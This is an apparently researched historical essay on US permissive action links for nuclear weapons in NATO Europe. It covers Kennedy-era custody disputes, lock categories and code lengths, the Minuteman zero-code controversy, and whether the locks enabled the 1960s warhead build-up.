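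The subcommittee sent its report to the new Kennedy administration early in 1961. The Pentagon's custody history, which the Nautilus Institute (2015) has put online, quotes it at length. The members seriously doubted that an American guard beside a loaded allied aircraft satisfied the Atomic Energy Act. They also objected that the Defense Department had set up the alert through secret arrangements without telling Congress. They wrote that the administration should ask Congress to change the law if it meant to continue the alert.

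Committee members called the existing custody "fictional" and objected partly because it misled the rest of Congress. Holifield told Lemnitzer that most other members of Congress thought the executive branch was following the law when it was evading it, and that the committee would be breaking faith with them if it kept quiet.

A lock might have kept a saboteur from launching a Jupiter missile, but it would not have protected the missile from gunfire. The subcommittee thought the Italian site it saw was vulnerable, and it asked for new measures against sabotage and for shielding against rifle fire. The United States also planned five sites with fifteen missiles in Turkey. The members opposed building these sites at all because they would be exposed and Turkish politics were unstable. They proposed assigning submarine-launched Polaris missiles to NATO instead.

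The group found that one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's supreme commander in Paris, General Lauris Norstad. It asked for better communications, more bomb-disposal staff, plans to evacuate weapons in an emergency, and protection against anyone X-raying them.

Accounts differ on how many weapons the subcommittee wanted to lock. The Pentagon's history lists a recommendation to install locks on every weapon in NATO Europe. Holifield remembered a narrower proposal, for locks on weapons that allies might seize. By 1962 he was complaining that the administration had gone too far.

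### What Kennedy's advisers found

Some of Kennedy's advisers shared the committee's alarm. On 21 February 1961 Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official who had spent six months studying nuclear safety, briefed Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was leading a review of NATO policy. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, described one alert site. Four guards stood outside a fence around two loaded F-84F fighter-bombers, and one American serviceman stood inside it. An American officer sat near a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Wiesner said that the pilots could clearly take off with the weapons if they wanted to, and that the United States was "violating the law".

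Stern added that a congressman had found the American key to a dual-key missile hanging on the wall of a control room. He said that the Pentagon's study of control over its own strategic forces had already produced the idea of a permissive link, the early name for the lock, and that the same principles could work in NATO. So both the Pentagon and the committee's consultants were thinking about locks. Engineers could design a lock that needed separate signals from Washington, the NATO commander and the host country.

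Wiesner also had an objection to the weapons that locks could not resolve. He thought any use of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe was bound to escalate, even if the president had authorised it.

### The halt

Four days before leaving office, Eisenhower approved a plan to move more nuclear weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission's custody into the field. On 7 February 1961 the commission told Kennedy that it would hold off so that he could review the plan. According to the custody history, the commissioners questioned whether the United States should keep sending weapons abroad, particularly to Western Europe, and thought the transfers were eroding civilian control. In May a White House aide, Belk, forwarded a summary showing that the commission would control less than a tenth of the stockpile under the latest presidential directive (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

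The commission's delay affected weapons for American forces as well as those for allies. In April Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, asked Kennedy to let American forces have their weapons. He agreed that nothing more should go to allied forces until the administration had finished studying NATO strategy. Kennedy followed this advice on 20 May, when he approved Eisenhower's plan on condition that no additional weapons went to support allied forces. He asked for studies of NATO strategy, with recommendations, before those shipments resumed.

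The weapons the United States already kept in Europe for allied use stayed in place, many of them on alert. American units in Europe could still receive new weapons. The formal halt lasted almost eleven months, until 10 April 1962, although Gilpatric later said that no substantial shipments had gone out since Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961.

The history's account of the May decision gives completion of the strategy studies as Kennedy's condition for resuming shipments, and does not mention locks. The studies grew out of Acheson's review, which Kennedy had adopted as policy in April. Acheson's group wanted NATO to build conventional forces strong enough to hold a Soviet attack. It recommended halting the deployment of existing nuclear systems, except where that was politically impossible, and quickly securing the weapons already in Europe against unauthorised use. These recommendations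 addressed separate problems. A perfect lock would have prevented unauthorised use, but it would not have made nuclear weapons a better substitute for conventional troops.

Looking back two years later, Maj. Smith wrote in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Goodpaster, February 6* that the president had approved a policy of restricting the nuclear build-up in Europe in 1961. Smith traced the policy to doubts about the weapons' military value and did not discuss locks.

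There is also evidence that Kennedy was thinking about control. The John F. Kennedy Library has a record of a presidential directive titled *Improving the Security of Nuclear Weapons In NATO Europe Against Unauthorized Use*, whose number suggests that it dates from early in the administration. According to a caption by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, worried about the security of the weapons and stopped the shipments "until plans to install PALs on the weapons were in the works". This fits the order of events, but it is an inference about motive, and the stated condition for resuming shipments was different.

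### The argument over locks in 1961

While the halt was in force, officials argued over whether locks were worth having. In March 1961 Stern sent Gilpatric a proposal for an "interlock", a mechanical or electronic device inside the weapon that would keep it from working until someone with the key released it. He thought it would reduce the risks of accidental detonation and misuse. The Joint Chiefs gave their view about two months later. In July John Pender, a State Department lawyer, compared the two positions in a memorandum, *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961).

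The Joint Chiefs thought the existing arrangements were satisfactory. They argued that absolute security would reduce readiness too much, so military needs had to be balanced against American law, politics and trust among allies. They regarded this as mainly a military decision, and were suspicious of anything that might let others bypass the normal chain of command.

Lemnitzer later told the committee that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war. If an explosion destroyed the headquarters with the codes, he said, American troops might be left holding weapons they could not fire. A device "hurried through" could in effect disarm them. This was a serious concern in 1961, when one allied unit had to allow for a four-hour delay in communications.

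Pender was not persuaded. He said the Joint Chiefs had begged the question by starting from the premise that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. He was most disturbed by their general attitude, which gave him the impression that commanders in the field would fire almost automatically once they thought they were under attack, without waiting for the president. If he was right, a lock whose code came from a distant headquarters would restrain American commanders as well as allies, which was a good reason for a president to want one and for the military to resist it.

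Pender thought Stern's device also had limits. The mechanical version would soon be available and would keep allies from firing a weapon they had seized, but it would do little to stop an American commander from firing too early. An electronic lock with its own communications might prevent both, but it was still years away.

A lock would not settle the legal dispute with Congress, either. Pender distinguished custody of a weapon from control over its use. An ally could still take a locked bomb, so the United States might still not meet the custody requirement. But the lock would probably remove the main motive for taking the bomb, which could make the committee less anxious about loaded allied aircraft.

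The Berlin crisis of summer 1961 made the matter more urgent. On 31 August Kennedy asked for a quick study of how to strengthen control of nuclear weapons in Europe, and the Pentagon gave the job to a task force under General Earle Partridge. Secretary of State Dean Rusk summarised its findings for Kennedy in a memorandum of 31 October, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*. Partridge found the safeguards on weapons for American forces adequate, but wanted stronger protection against the seizure of weapons meant for allies, and urged the government to speed up work on the permissive link. His task force also feared that, under the existing safety and release procedures, an attack might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorise their use, which gave some support to the Joint Chiefs.

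Kennedy had also asked about deployment, meaning where the weapons were and which units held them. Partridge did not address this in his draft. After someone pointed out the omission, he added a single sentence saying that he considered Norstad's deployment appropriate.

Rusk attached a draft letter for Kennedy to sign. It included the question of whether Norstad's wish to keep nuclear weapons away from front-line units would affect the deployment of weapons such as the Davy Crockett, a very small, short-range missile, "at least before the permissive link is available". This is the closest these records come to a rule against deploying weapons without locks. But the question linked deployment to the arrival of locks for only one kind of weapon, which was useful only in the hands of front-line troops, and did not set a general condition for ending the halt.

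### Why the shipments resumed

On 16 March 1962, Gilpatric recommended resuming the shipments. He reported that the Defense Department had finished the studies Kennedy wanted and had corrected weaknesses in security, communications and custody. The department was also urgently developing a lock for the weapons that supported allied forces. He warned that withholding warheads for systems the United States had already agreed to support would be extremely disruptive to the alliance.

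Kennedy agreed at a meeting on 6 April. Four days later, in a directive called National Security Action Memorandum 143, he authorised a set number of weapons for allied forces and ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to produce locks for such weapons as soon as practicable. He would have to approve any further shipments case by case.

Officials explained the decision to senior members of the Joint Committee on 1 May. As the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* records, Gilpatric said that about 500 warheads had been in place before the halt. The United States would now send 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for battlefield weapons and 480 for air defence, bringing the total for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July. Kennedy had attached several conditions:

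- No two-stage weapons, the more powerful kind in which one nuclear explosion sets off another, would go on alert aircraft, whether American or allied.
- Turkish strike aircraft would get no nuclear weapons for the time being.
- Officials would review all the shipments in the light of future decisions on NATO strategy.
- Locks would have top priority, first for the Jupiter missiles and then for other weapons.

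Holifield asked about the locks, and Gilpatric told him the shipments would go ahead before the locks were installed. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, hoped to start fitting locks to the Jupiters late that summer, then move on to aircraft bombs and newer missiles. The number of warheads for allied forces would therefore triple immediately, but the first locks were months away and most would come later. In the meantime, the risk of unauthorised use could rise unless better guards and procedures offset the larger number of weapons.

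The officials at the briefing justified the shipments mostly by pointing to earlier promises. The United States had encouraged allies to buy or build aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear warheads, and now felt bound to supply the warheads. Gilpatric admitted that this was "putting the cart before the horse". Bundy feared that if the United States broke its promises, NATO might split into a series of national nuclear forces. Gilpatric also said that allied units faced Soviet forces with nuclear weapons and could not go without such weapons themselves.

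The United States had made many of those promises before Kennedy took an interest in locks. NATO's governing council had approved force plans for the years up to 1963 in May 1958. In May 1961 the State and Defense Departments reviewed the delivery systems in those plans to see which the United States could still cancel, and identified those it could not drop without serious political harm. Gilpatric had also reported in March 1961 that the American military's own nuclear requirements would double by 1969 if plans stayed as they were.

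Several committee members raised objections that locks did not address. Senator Henry Jackson thought the shipments amounted to proliferation and would weaken the American case against the Soviet Union giving nuclear weapons to its satellite states or China. Holifield expected the allies to use the warheads as an excuse to neglect their conventional forces. Nobody asked the administration to wait for the locks, and the committee did not try to stop the shipments.

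To prevent this from happening again, Kennedy ordered the Defense Department in October 1962 to get his approval in principle before it gave an ally delivery systems, warheads or secret design information for training. According to his directive, such programmes were hard to stop once they had begun.

The case for the enabling claim is therefore weaker than the sequence of halt, locks and shipments suggests. Gilpatric cited progress on locks when he asked Kennedy to resume shipments, and Kennedy ordered locks in the same directive that released the weapons, so the prospect of locks probably eased the decision. But Gilpatric also had other improvements to report and promises to keep, and he was willing to ship the weapons unlocked. A plan for locks at most helped permit the shipments, and there is no document in which Kennedy says he would have refused without one.

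### Wiesner's four purposes for a lock

After the shipments resumed, Kennedy still had to decide how many weapons to lock. He asked Wiesner to review the available equipment, and Wiesner replied on 29 May. His memorandum accompanies the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Protect a weapon from a single "psychotic".
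2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures gave some protection against a disturbed individual, and that the new equipment would probably make that protection decisive. He said the equipment would also "certainly deter" troops from using their weapons without authority. He did not review the legal and political requirements.

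Forcible seizure was the hardest problem. Wiesner wrote that no lock could fully solve it until engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Designers of the first combination lock for the Jupiter expected that an intruder who could take the warhead apart would need only two to four hours to get past the lock. The locks were therefore weakest against an organised revolt by allied soldiers, the danger that had led Agnew to suggest them. The delay might still give American or loyal allied forces time to recover the weapon.

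The equipment consisted of coded locks built into some weapons, and simpler combination locks and safes for others. Wiesner called it good enough for a crash programme, although he expected better designs later. It included nothing specific for the Davy Crockett, which was particularly hard to secure because it was small and likely to be positioned near the front.

### Five options and their cost

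The Atomic Energy Commission had worked out five programmes for Wiesner, each covering more weapons than the last. The figures below come from his memorandum, which survives in a second White House copy.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Installation complete | Total cost | Spending in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
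| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, including those British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | All weapons for allied forces and all US weapons sent to NATO, except those on US systems in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
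| V | As option IV, plus US weapons in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

The cheapest option would have covered the weapons that most alarmed the committee, including the bombs on alert aircraft, by mid-1963. Locking every weapon meant for allies would have cost $10.2 million. The remaining $13.2 million of option V, more than half its cost, would have paid for locks on weapons that American forces were to deliver themselves.

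Even the full programme would cost only about an eighth of what Strategic Air Command had obtained for its airborne alert. Wiesner concluded that neither money nor technology was an obstacle, and that Kennedy could choose based solely on what he wanted the locks to achieve.

### Giving the codes to the field

Wiesner also answered the military's complaint about readiness. He did not expect the equipment to make the weapons less reliable, but they would not work if the code failed to arrive. He pointed out that the government could keep the codes at any level of command. In the simplest arrangement, a unit would receive the code by the same route as an order to fire. If that seemed too risky, the government could give the code to the American custodian with the unit and "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today".

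This made the locks easier to accept, because a commander who feared losing contact could ask for the codes in advance. It also made the locks a weaker safeguard than they appeared to be. A president might keep the codes in Washington in quiet times and release them in a crisis, when soldiers would be most frightened and communications most likely to fail. The weapons would then be about as easy to misuse as before, and there might be more of them near the front.

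A government that can switch off tight control gives up little readiness by adopting it. For the claim that locks enabled forward deployment, that ability therefore matters more than the strength of the lock. But the lock offers reassurance only while the government withholds the codes.

### Kennedy chooses the widest option

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160. He chose option V and committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed" to NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces. He told the Defense Department to draw up an installation schedule and the Atomic Energy Commission to study more advanced locks. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the government's top priority.

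The phrase "to be dispersed" shows that Kennedy expected more weapons to go to Europe, but not that he would send them because of the locks. He had released about 1,000 warheads two months earlier, and in June he did not order commanders to hold back weapons until they had locks.

Kennedy gave no reason in his directive for including American forces. One reason may have been diplomatic, since locking only allied weapons would have shown allies that the United States distrusted them. Holifield said that officials from the White House, State and Defense had argued for "uniformity" within NATO, and that they had already removed two-stage weapons from American alert aircraft after deciding not to give them to allied aircraft. Pender's fear that American commanders might fire weapons on their own initiative would have been another reason to lock all of them.

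### What the committee thought premature

The committee had asked for locks, but it now thought Kennedy was installing too many. At a meeting on 18 September 1962, shortly before Lemnitzer left to take command in Europe, Holifield told him the committee feared a "premature" decision to put locks on all weapons systems before anyone had experience of operating the locks. The administration had asked Congress for $23.3 million to install them.

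Holifield objected to locks on American weapons, particularly those on American ships. No ally could get at them, so he saw no benefit that would justify a possible delay in firing. He wanted locks used selectively, to guard against saboteurs, spies and rebellious allies. Lemnitzer agreed, and said the Joint Chiefs now accepted that locks were useful in some areas but worried about installing them on weapons "strictly" in American custody.

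The committee and the Joint Chiefs had thus moved closer since 1961. Both would accept a device that restrained foreigners but were not keen on one that restrained American forces. Neither Holifield nor Lemnitzer suggested that a lock would justify sending more weapons. Lemnitzer said that Europe needed tactical nuclear weapons and would probably need more, but his reason was the strength of Soviet forces.

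Custody had already improved without the locks. Holifield told Lemnitzer that a recent inspection had found much better security for NATO's nuclear weapons, and that the military was choosing and training American custodians more carefully, including by checking their emotional stability. But he still thought custody of the weapons on alert aircraft was a fiction, and wanted the administration to change either the practice or the law.

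On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy withdrew part of an earlier directive and allowed NATO's alert aircraft to carry weapons that the directive had kept off them. Censors have removed the details from the custody history, but the change probably concerned the two-stage weapons he had barred in April. Under Wiesner's fastest timetable, the allied alert aircraft would not all have locked bombs until June 1963.

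## How the locks work, from combination locks to twelve-digit codes

Kennedy ordered several kinds of locks in June 1962 because engineers could not fit one design to every weapon. Wiesner's White House memorandum proposed an electromechanical coded switch for aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles. On bombs that could not easily take the switch, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, a removable part that American custodians already withheld from many weapons.

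Custodians would keep the plugs for those bombs in "self-destruct safes", presumably so that forcing a safe open would ruin the plug. The same kind of safe would hold the plugs for Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles and for 8-inch artillery shells.

Agnew and his colleagues had worked out the basic layout of the coded switch by January 1961. A small decoder sat in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon, with a cable running to a connector near the surface. The decoder kept the arming circuits open until the right code came through the cable. Wiesner also recommended building an improved electronic lock into all future weapons, so that the government would always have the option of using one.

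### Categories A to F

American engineers sorted the coded switches into lettered categories. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) covers categories A, B and D, along with the older combination locks. Its catalogue date must be too early, because the text refers to the Department of Energy, which was created in 1977. Elliott's *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (2005) also describes categories C and F. Category C may have been just a late version of B, and the published lists have no category E.

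| Type | Digits in code | What it added | Weapons that carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3, later 4 or 5 | A mechanical barrier to arming | Demolition charges, artillery shells, Honest John, Nike Hercules |
| A | 4 | A coded switch inside the warhead, which a soldier opened with a portable device | Pershing missile |
| B | 4 | Code entry from the cockpit; on later models, a limit on wrong tries | B28, B43, B53 and early B61 bombs |
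| C | 6 | A longer code and a limit on wrong tries | Uncertain |
| D | 6 | Several valid codes, plus codes for training and for disabling the weapon | Lance missile, later B61 bombs, some artillery shells |
| F | 12 | A much longer code; too many wrong tries disable the weapon | B61 bombs for fighter-bombers |

Being able to enter the code from the cockpit mattered most for aircraft on alert. With a category A switch, a soldier had to plug a device into the weapon on the ground, so a pilot who took off with an unlocked bomb could use it at any time. With category B, the aircraft could take off with its bomb locked, and the crew could enter the code in flight. The later B-1 bomber lacked this feature. Elliott notes that ground crews must unlock its bombs before take-off, and a separate coded system then keeps the aircrew from releasing them without authority.

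Category D let a headquarters release some weapons without releasing the rest. Each switch held six codes, any of which would unlock it, and commanders could give different groups of weapons different codes. A training code made the weapon respond as if someone had armed it, so crews could practise the whole procedure on a real weapon. Elliott dates these advances to the 1980s, but engineers first designed category D for Lance, which entered service in the 1970s.

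According to Elliott's inventory of the American stockpile, by 2005 the B61 bombs for fighter-bombers had category F locks, while the bombs for the B-2, a long-range bomber, had category D. The longest codes were therefore on the kind of bomb the United States kept at allied bases.

### The odds of guessing

A code of n digits has 10ⁿ possible values. Someone who enters k different codes at random has a k in 10ⁿ chance of finding the right one. The number of tries that real locks allow is not public, so the five tries in this table are only an illustration.

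| Digits | Possible codes | Chance of success in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 5 in a trillion, or 1 in 200 billion |

The limit on tries was at least as important as the longer codes. Category A switches had no limit. Elliott explains that their designers assumed the weapon would stay in fairly safe hands, where a rogue officer would not have time to try every code. A thief who stole the weapon might have. A limit of five tries would have cut the thief's chance of finding the code from near certainty to 1 in 2,000 without adding a digit.

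Category D's extra codes made guessing slightly easier. If any of six codes will open the lock, the chance of opening it in five tries rises from 5 to about 30 in a million, which is still far below the chance with a single four-digit code.

The chance of guessing a code also rises with the number of weapons seized. A group that seized 100 weapons with four-digit codes and tried five codes on each would have about a 5 percent chance of unlocking at least one. With twelve-digit codes, the chance would be about 5 in 10 billion.

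These figures assume that the codes are random and that no insider has leaked or misused them. They also don't cover attempts to bypass the lock, which weapons designers saw as the harder problem from the start. In 1961 the Livermore laboratory began work on a weapon that would become useless if anyone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 it had shown that the approach could work. Designers later used this approach with categories D and F. A weapon that has disabled itself has to go back to the factory.

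### Where the codes are kept

The president carries codes that establish his identity, so that officers who receive an order can check that it is genuine. He does not carry the codes that unlock the weapons. Headquarters can send those with the order.

Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), the order to use a weapon on an allied aircraft takes two routes. NATO commanders authorize the allied unit to carry out the mission, and American commanders authorize the American custodians to hand over the weapon and release it for use. The custodians hand it over only after valid orders have arrived by both routes. The manual requires the same control in a crisis or war as in peacetime.

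Deciding where to keep the codes raises the always/never dilemma again. If only one headquarters holds them, an enemy could destroy it or cut it off, but as Elliott notes, the farther down the chain of command the codes go, the more people can leak or misuse them. The same lock therefore gives tight control when a distant headquarters holds the code, but when the custodian at the base holds it, the lock adds little to the old arrangements, as Wiesner had told Kennedy.

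Once a headquarters has released a code, the lock gives little protection until someone changes the code, so changing codes quickly is a large part of keeping control. From 1995 the Sandia weapons laboratory led work on a new code management system with nine software and five hardware products. Sandia Lab News (2002) reported that it went into operation for weapons in Europe on 30 November 2001. Staff at headquarters and bases use it to lock, unlock and recode weapons. It also keeps messages secret and shows whether they are authentic. By spring 2004 the system served all American weapons with permissive action links.

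Under the new system, the government still had to decide whether to send out the codes during a crisis. Faster recoding makes it easier to take back control afterward, which may also make leaders more willing to send the codes out.

### The Minuteman zeros

The Minuteman, a long-range missile in underground silos in the United States, had a coded control that for years did very little. The control was part of the launch equipment rather than a permissive action link in the warhead, and the Defense Department's 1996 manual lists it separately as the Positive Enable System. A two-officer crew had to "enable" a missile before it would accept a launch command. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compared this step to cocking a pistol.

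The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the missile until officials had considered a feasibility report. According to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), Strategic Air Command set the locks to all zeros, and the launch checklist told crews to make sure nobody had dialled in any other digit. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had believed that the force was under central control, and he later told Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, that he had personally seen to it that the locks went in. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

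The Air Force disputed this and told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with extracts from Air Force documents. In the June 1973 technical manual, the normal setting of the eight code switches is 00000000. The launch checklist includes a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. By March 1978, the checklist required the crew to insert an unlock code before turning the switch. According to Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, this changed because the command removed the enable code from the launch centres and installed panels that could enable missiles only with a code sent in the launch order.

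The documents support Blair's main point that before 1977 a crew could enable its missiles without receiving a code from outside. The Air Force's denial could still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the equipment may have stored a number other than zeros and released it while the dials showed zeros. That would have made no practical difference to a crew that wanted to launch without orders.

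Such a crew would have faced other obstacles. In Elliott's description of Minuteman procedures, both officers had to turn their keys and a second launch centre had to join in, or the launch would be delayed for several hours. Blair served as a launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*. He had no direct knowledge of the earlier years, back to 1962, and relied on the absence of unlock codes from earlier manuals.

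Blair's accounts differ on why the Air Force changed the panels. In 2004 he described his own campaign to make the service take terrorists seriously, which included an article he co-wrote in 1977. The command's history, which he quoted in 2015, links the new panels to a programme called Rivet Save. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining officers would have to serve alert shifts more often, so the command proposed to let one of the two officers on each shift sleep. That conflicted with the two-man rule, which required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. The new panels compensated for the lack of a second officer keeping watch.

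Here a better lock clearly allowed people to relax another safeguard, as expected under the enabling claim, although the change was to staffing rather than deployment. People already wanted to save money, and the lock removed an objection to the change. Practice probably changed less than the rules did, because by Blair's account crews had been sleeping on duty all along.

### How long the fitting took

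Accounts disagree about when the first European programme ended. The completion date some give, September 1962, at a cost of $23 million, is implausible because Kennedy had signed the order only in June, and Holifield and Lemnitzer were still discussing the administration's request for the money on 18 September. During the Cuban missile crisis in October, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no locks. The American commander there had orders to destroy them if anyone tried to launch them without Kennedy's permission.

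The $23 million figure is for the widest of Wiesner's five options, which he expected to be complete in August 1964. That is the better date for the end of the first programme, but he forecast it before work began, so some weapons may still have lacked locks then.

In 1974, two NATO members, almost certainly Greece and Turkey, fought each other. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned at the time that many American tactical nuclear weapons still had no permissive action links. He also heard that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Either the first programme had missed some weapons or others had arrived later without locks. Fitting the remaining locks took about two more years.

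In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, and some of these locks were in use as late as 1987. The 1976 and 1981 figures are compatible if officials counted mechanical locks when they declared the fitting complete.

The Navy was even slower, adding coded controls in about 1997. For decades before that, its missile submarines relied on procedures that needed the cooperation of most of the crew, partly because messages to a submerged submarine are slow and unreliable. The Department of Defense handbook now lists submarines among the forces that need a code from outside before they can launch.

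For at least twelve years after Kennedy's order, the United States kept some tactical nuclear weapons in service without the locks. The locks may have made deployment more acceptable, but officials did not treat a working lock on every weapon as a requirement.

### Strong links, weak links and sensors

Engineers use separate devices to prevent accidental detonation. In a modern American weapon, a barrier surrounds the parts that set off the explosion and keeps out stray electricity from lightning, a fire or a damaged aircraft. The signal to detonate must cross this barrier through switches called strong links. A strong link stays open, blocking the signal, until it receives one particular pattern of electrical pulses. Elliott describes a typical pattern as a sequence of 24 events, and a single error locks the switch.

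A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to explode but that fails early under stress. One example is a capacitor that heat destroys. In a fire, the capacitor should fail while the strong links and the barrier are still intact, so that the weapon is already inoperable if they later fail.

Each modern weapon has two strong links. The first responds to a signal that a person must supply, and the second to a signal from sensors that detect the weapon's flight. On a missile, for example, an accelerometer can tell whether the warhead has really been launched. If an accident has a one in a thousand chance of getting past each strong link, and the two fail independently, the chance of getting past both is

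1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

which meets the official limit for an accident. If one flaw could defeat both links, the multiplication would no longer hold, which is why engineers use two different designs.

A strong link resembles a permissive action link in that both require the right input. But the pattern for a strong link is not normally secret, and engineers can use the same one in every weapon of a type, because it only has to differ from anything that lightning or a short circuit could produce. The code for a permissive action link must be secret because it has to stop a person who is trying to unlock the weapon without authorization. Flight sensors may hinder a thief who has a bomb but no aircraft, though not a pilot who has both.

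### What a lock leaves uncovered

Guards, fences and storage vaults, not locks, stop people from taking a weapon. A thief with a locked bomb would still have its nuclear material and conventional explosives. Some weapons have a system that lets the people guarding them disable important parts, and some have one that damages those parts automatically when it detects tampering. According to the Defense Department handbook, neither system is on every weapon.

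The technology still falls short of the official aims. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved that August, requires research into ways of making a weapon impossible to use without authority unless someone remanufactures it. Wiesner asked for research towards much the same goal in 1962. For now, the order allows equipment that only delays an intruder, and the length of the required delay is classified.

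Locks also do not prevent accidents. Elliott argues that the crash at Palomares would have been far less serious if the bombs had contained insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off on impact, and a fire-resistant casing around the nuclear core. Kristensen recalled in an article for the Arms Control Association that in 2005 he disclosed an Air Force safety review, which had found that some maintenance procedures created a risk of lightning setting off a nuclear detonation.

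The lock opens for anyone with the right code, and the president can order the code's release. Jacobson wrote in 2018 that no member of the Cabinet could curb the president's authority to order a nuclear strike. A permissive action link keeps other people from usurping that authority but does not guard against a bad decision by the president.

The protection is also weaker once a nuclear war has begun. An article in War on the Rocks points out that American controls focus on preventing use before the president has authorised any. It argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, when leaders most need tight control to keep the war from spreading.

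## 1962 to 1971: Did the locks cause the build-up in Europe?

In Rome on 23 September 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the number of American nuclear warheads in Europe was approaching 7,000. Unredacted's *Are the British More Open about Nuclear History than the U.S.?* describes the figure as a leak, while the Department of Defense's custody history calls it a public statement. The New York Times reported in a headline on 24 September that the number had doubled in five years. Kennedy ordered the locks early in that period, so the doubling is a natural test of the claim that they enabled the build-up.

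### The numbers

McNamara had given more detail to NATO defence ministers in Paris on 31 May 1965. By the middle of that month, he said, the United States had over 5,900 nuclear weapons in Western Europe: 2,400 tactical missiles, 1,240 aircraft bombs, 990 air-defence weapons, 975 artillery shells and 340 demolition charges. It planned to send about 1,800 more within a year. He had reason to stress these numbers, because some allies suspected that Washington wanted to withdraw its nuclear weapons from their defence.

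The deployment peaked at 7,300 weapons in 1971, according to Kristensen, in *United States Removes Nuclear Weapons From German Base, Documents Indicate*.

| Date | US nuclear weapons in NATO Europe | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Almost 3,000 | Estimate by Norris, Arkin and Burr |
| December 1964 | About 5,400 | Worked back from McNamara's statement that the total rose 10 percent by May |
| May 1965 | Over 5,900 | McNamara in Paris |
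| September 1966 | Approaching 7,000 | McNamara in Rome |
| 1971 | 7,300 | Kristensen |

From 1960 to 1966 the United States added about 4,000 weapons, or nearly 700 a year, compared with roughly 500 a year in the 1950s. Over the next five years it added only about 300 in all.

Most of the weapons were in West Germany. Norris estimates that Greece, Italy and Turkey together had 478 in mid-1962, up from 408 a year earlier. Belgium received its first weapons in November 1963 and was the only new host country after Kennedy ordered the locks. West Germany received several new types: the Sergeant missile (range 140 km) in April 1963, the Pershing missile (range 740 km) in April 1964, and 155 mm artillery shells in February 1965.

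Weapons for allied forces made up much of the growth. Kennedy's release of April 1962 was to triple their number to roughly 1,580. In January 1964 the Pentagon proposed almost tripling the number it was authorised to send to allied forces, while slightly reducing the number for American forces based abroad. President Johnson approved a version of this plan in June, but he was concerned about the growth in weapons for allies and told the State and Defense Departments to make sure that excessive stockpiles abroad did not raise the chance of a nuclear accident or a war.

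### Why the locks get the credit

Kennedy lifted the halt on allied shipments in the same directive that ordered the first locks. Much of the build-up that followed went to allied forces, whose hold on the weapons had alarmed Congress. If locks removed an objection to deployment, they should have had the most effect there. The National Security Council also gave the locks the highest national priority in March 1963.

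Later accounts often cite Stein and Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) for the view that locks let the United States distribute its weapons more widely in Europe. According to these accounts, the Soviet Union would have found it harder to destroy or capture dispersed weapons, and the locks kept even the most distant ones under American control.

This argument is about where the weapons were kept, and a government can spread its weapons out without adding any. The military also wanted to spread them out before the locks existed. In 1955 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that using many sites would make the stockpile less vulnerable. So even if the argument is right, the locks permitted something the military already wanted.

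### Growth started before the locks and stopped after them

By the end of 1960 the United States had sent 13 types of nuclear weapon to NATO Europe. Between June 1962, when Kennedy ordered the locks, and the peak of the build-up in 1971, Norris lists only five new types.

The largest known increase in weapons for allied forces also came before the locks could have protected them. In April 1962 Kennedy released about 1,000 warheads for allies, months before the first locks were due. By December 1963 the total number of weapons in Western Europe was 60 percent higher than in 1961, an increase of perhaps 2,000. If the warheads Kennedy released arrived on schedule, they account for about half of that increase.

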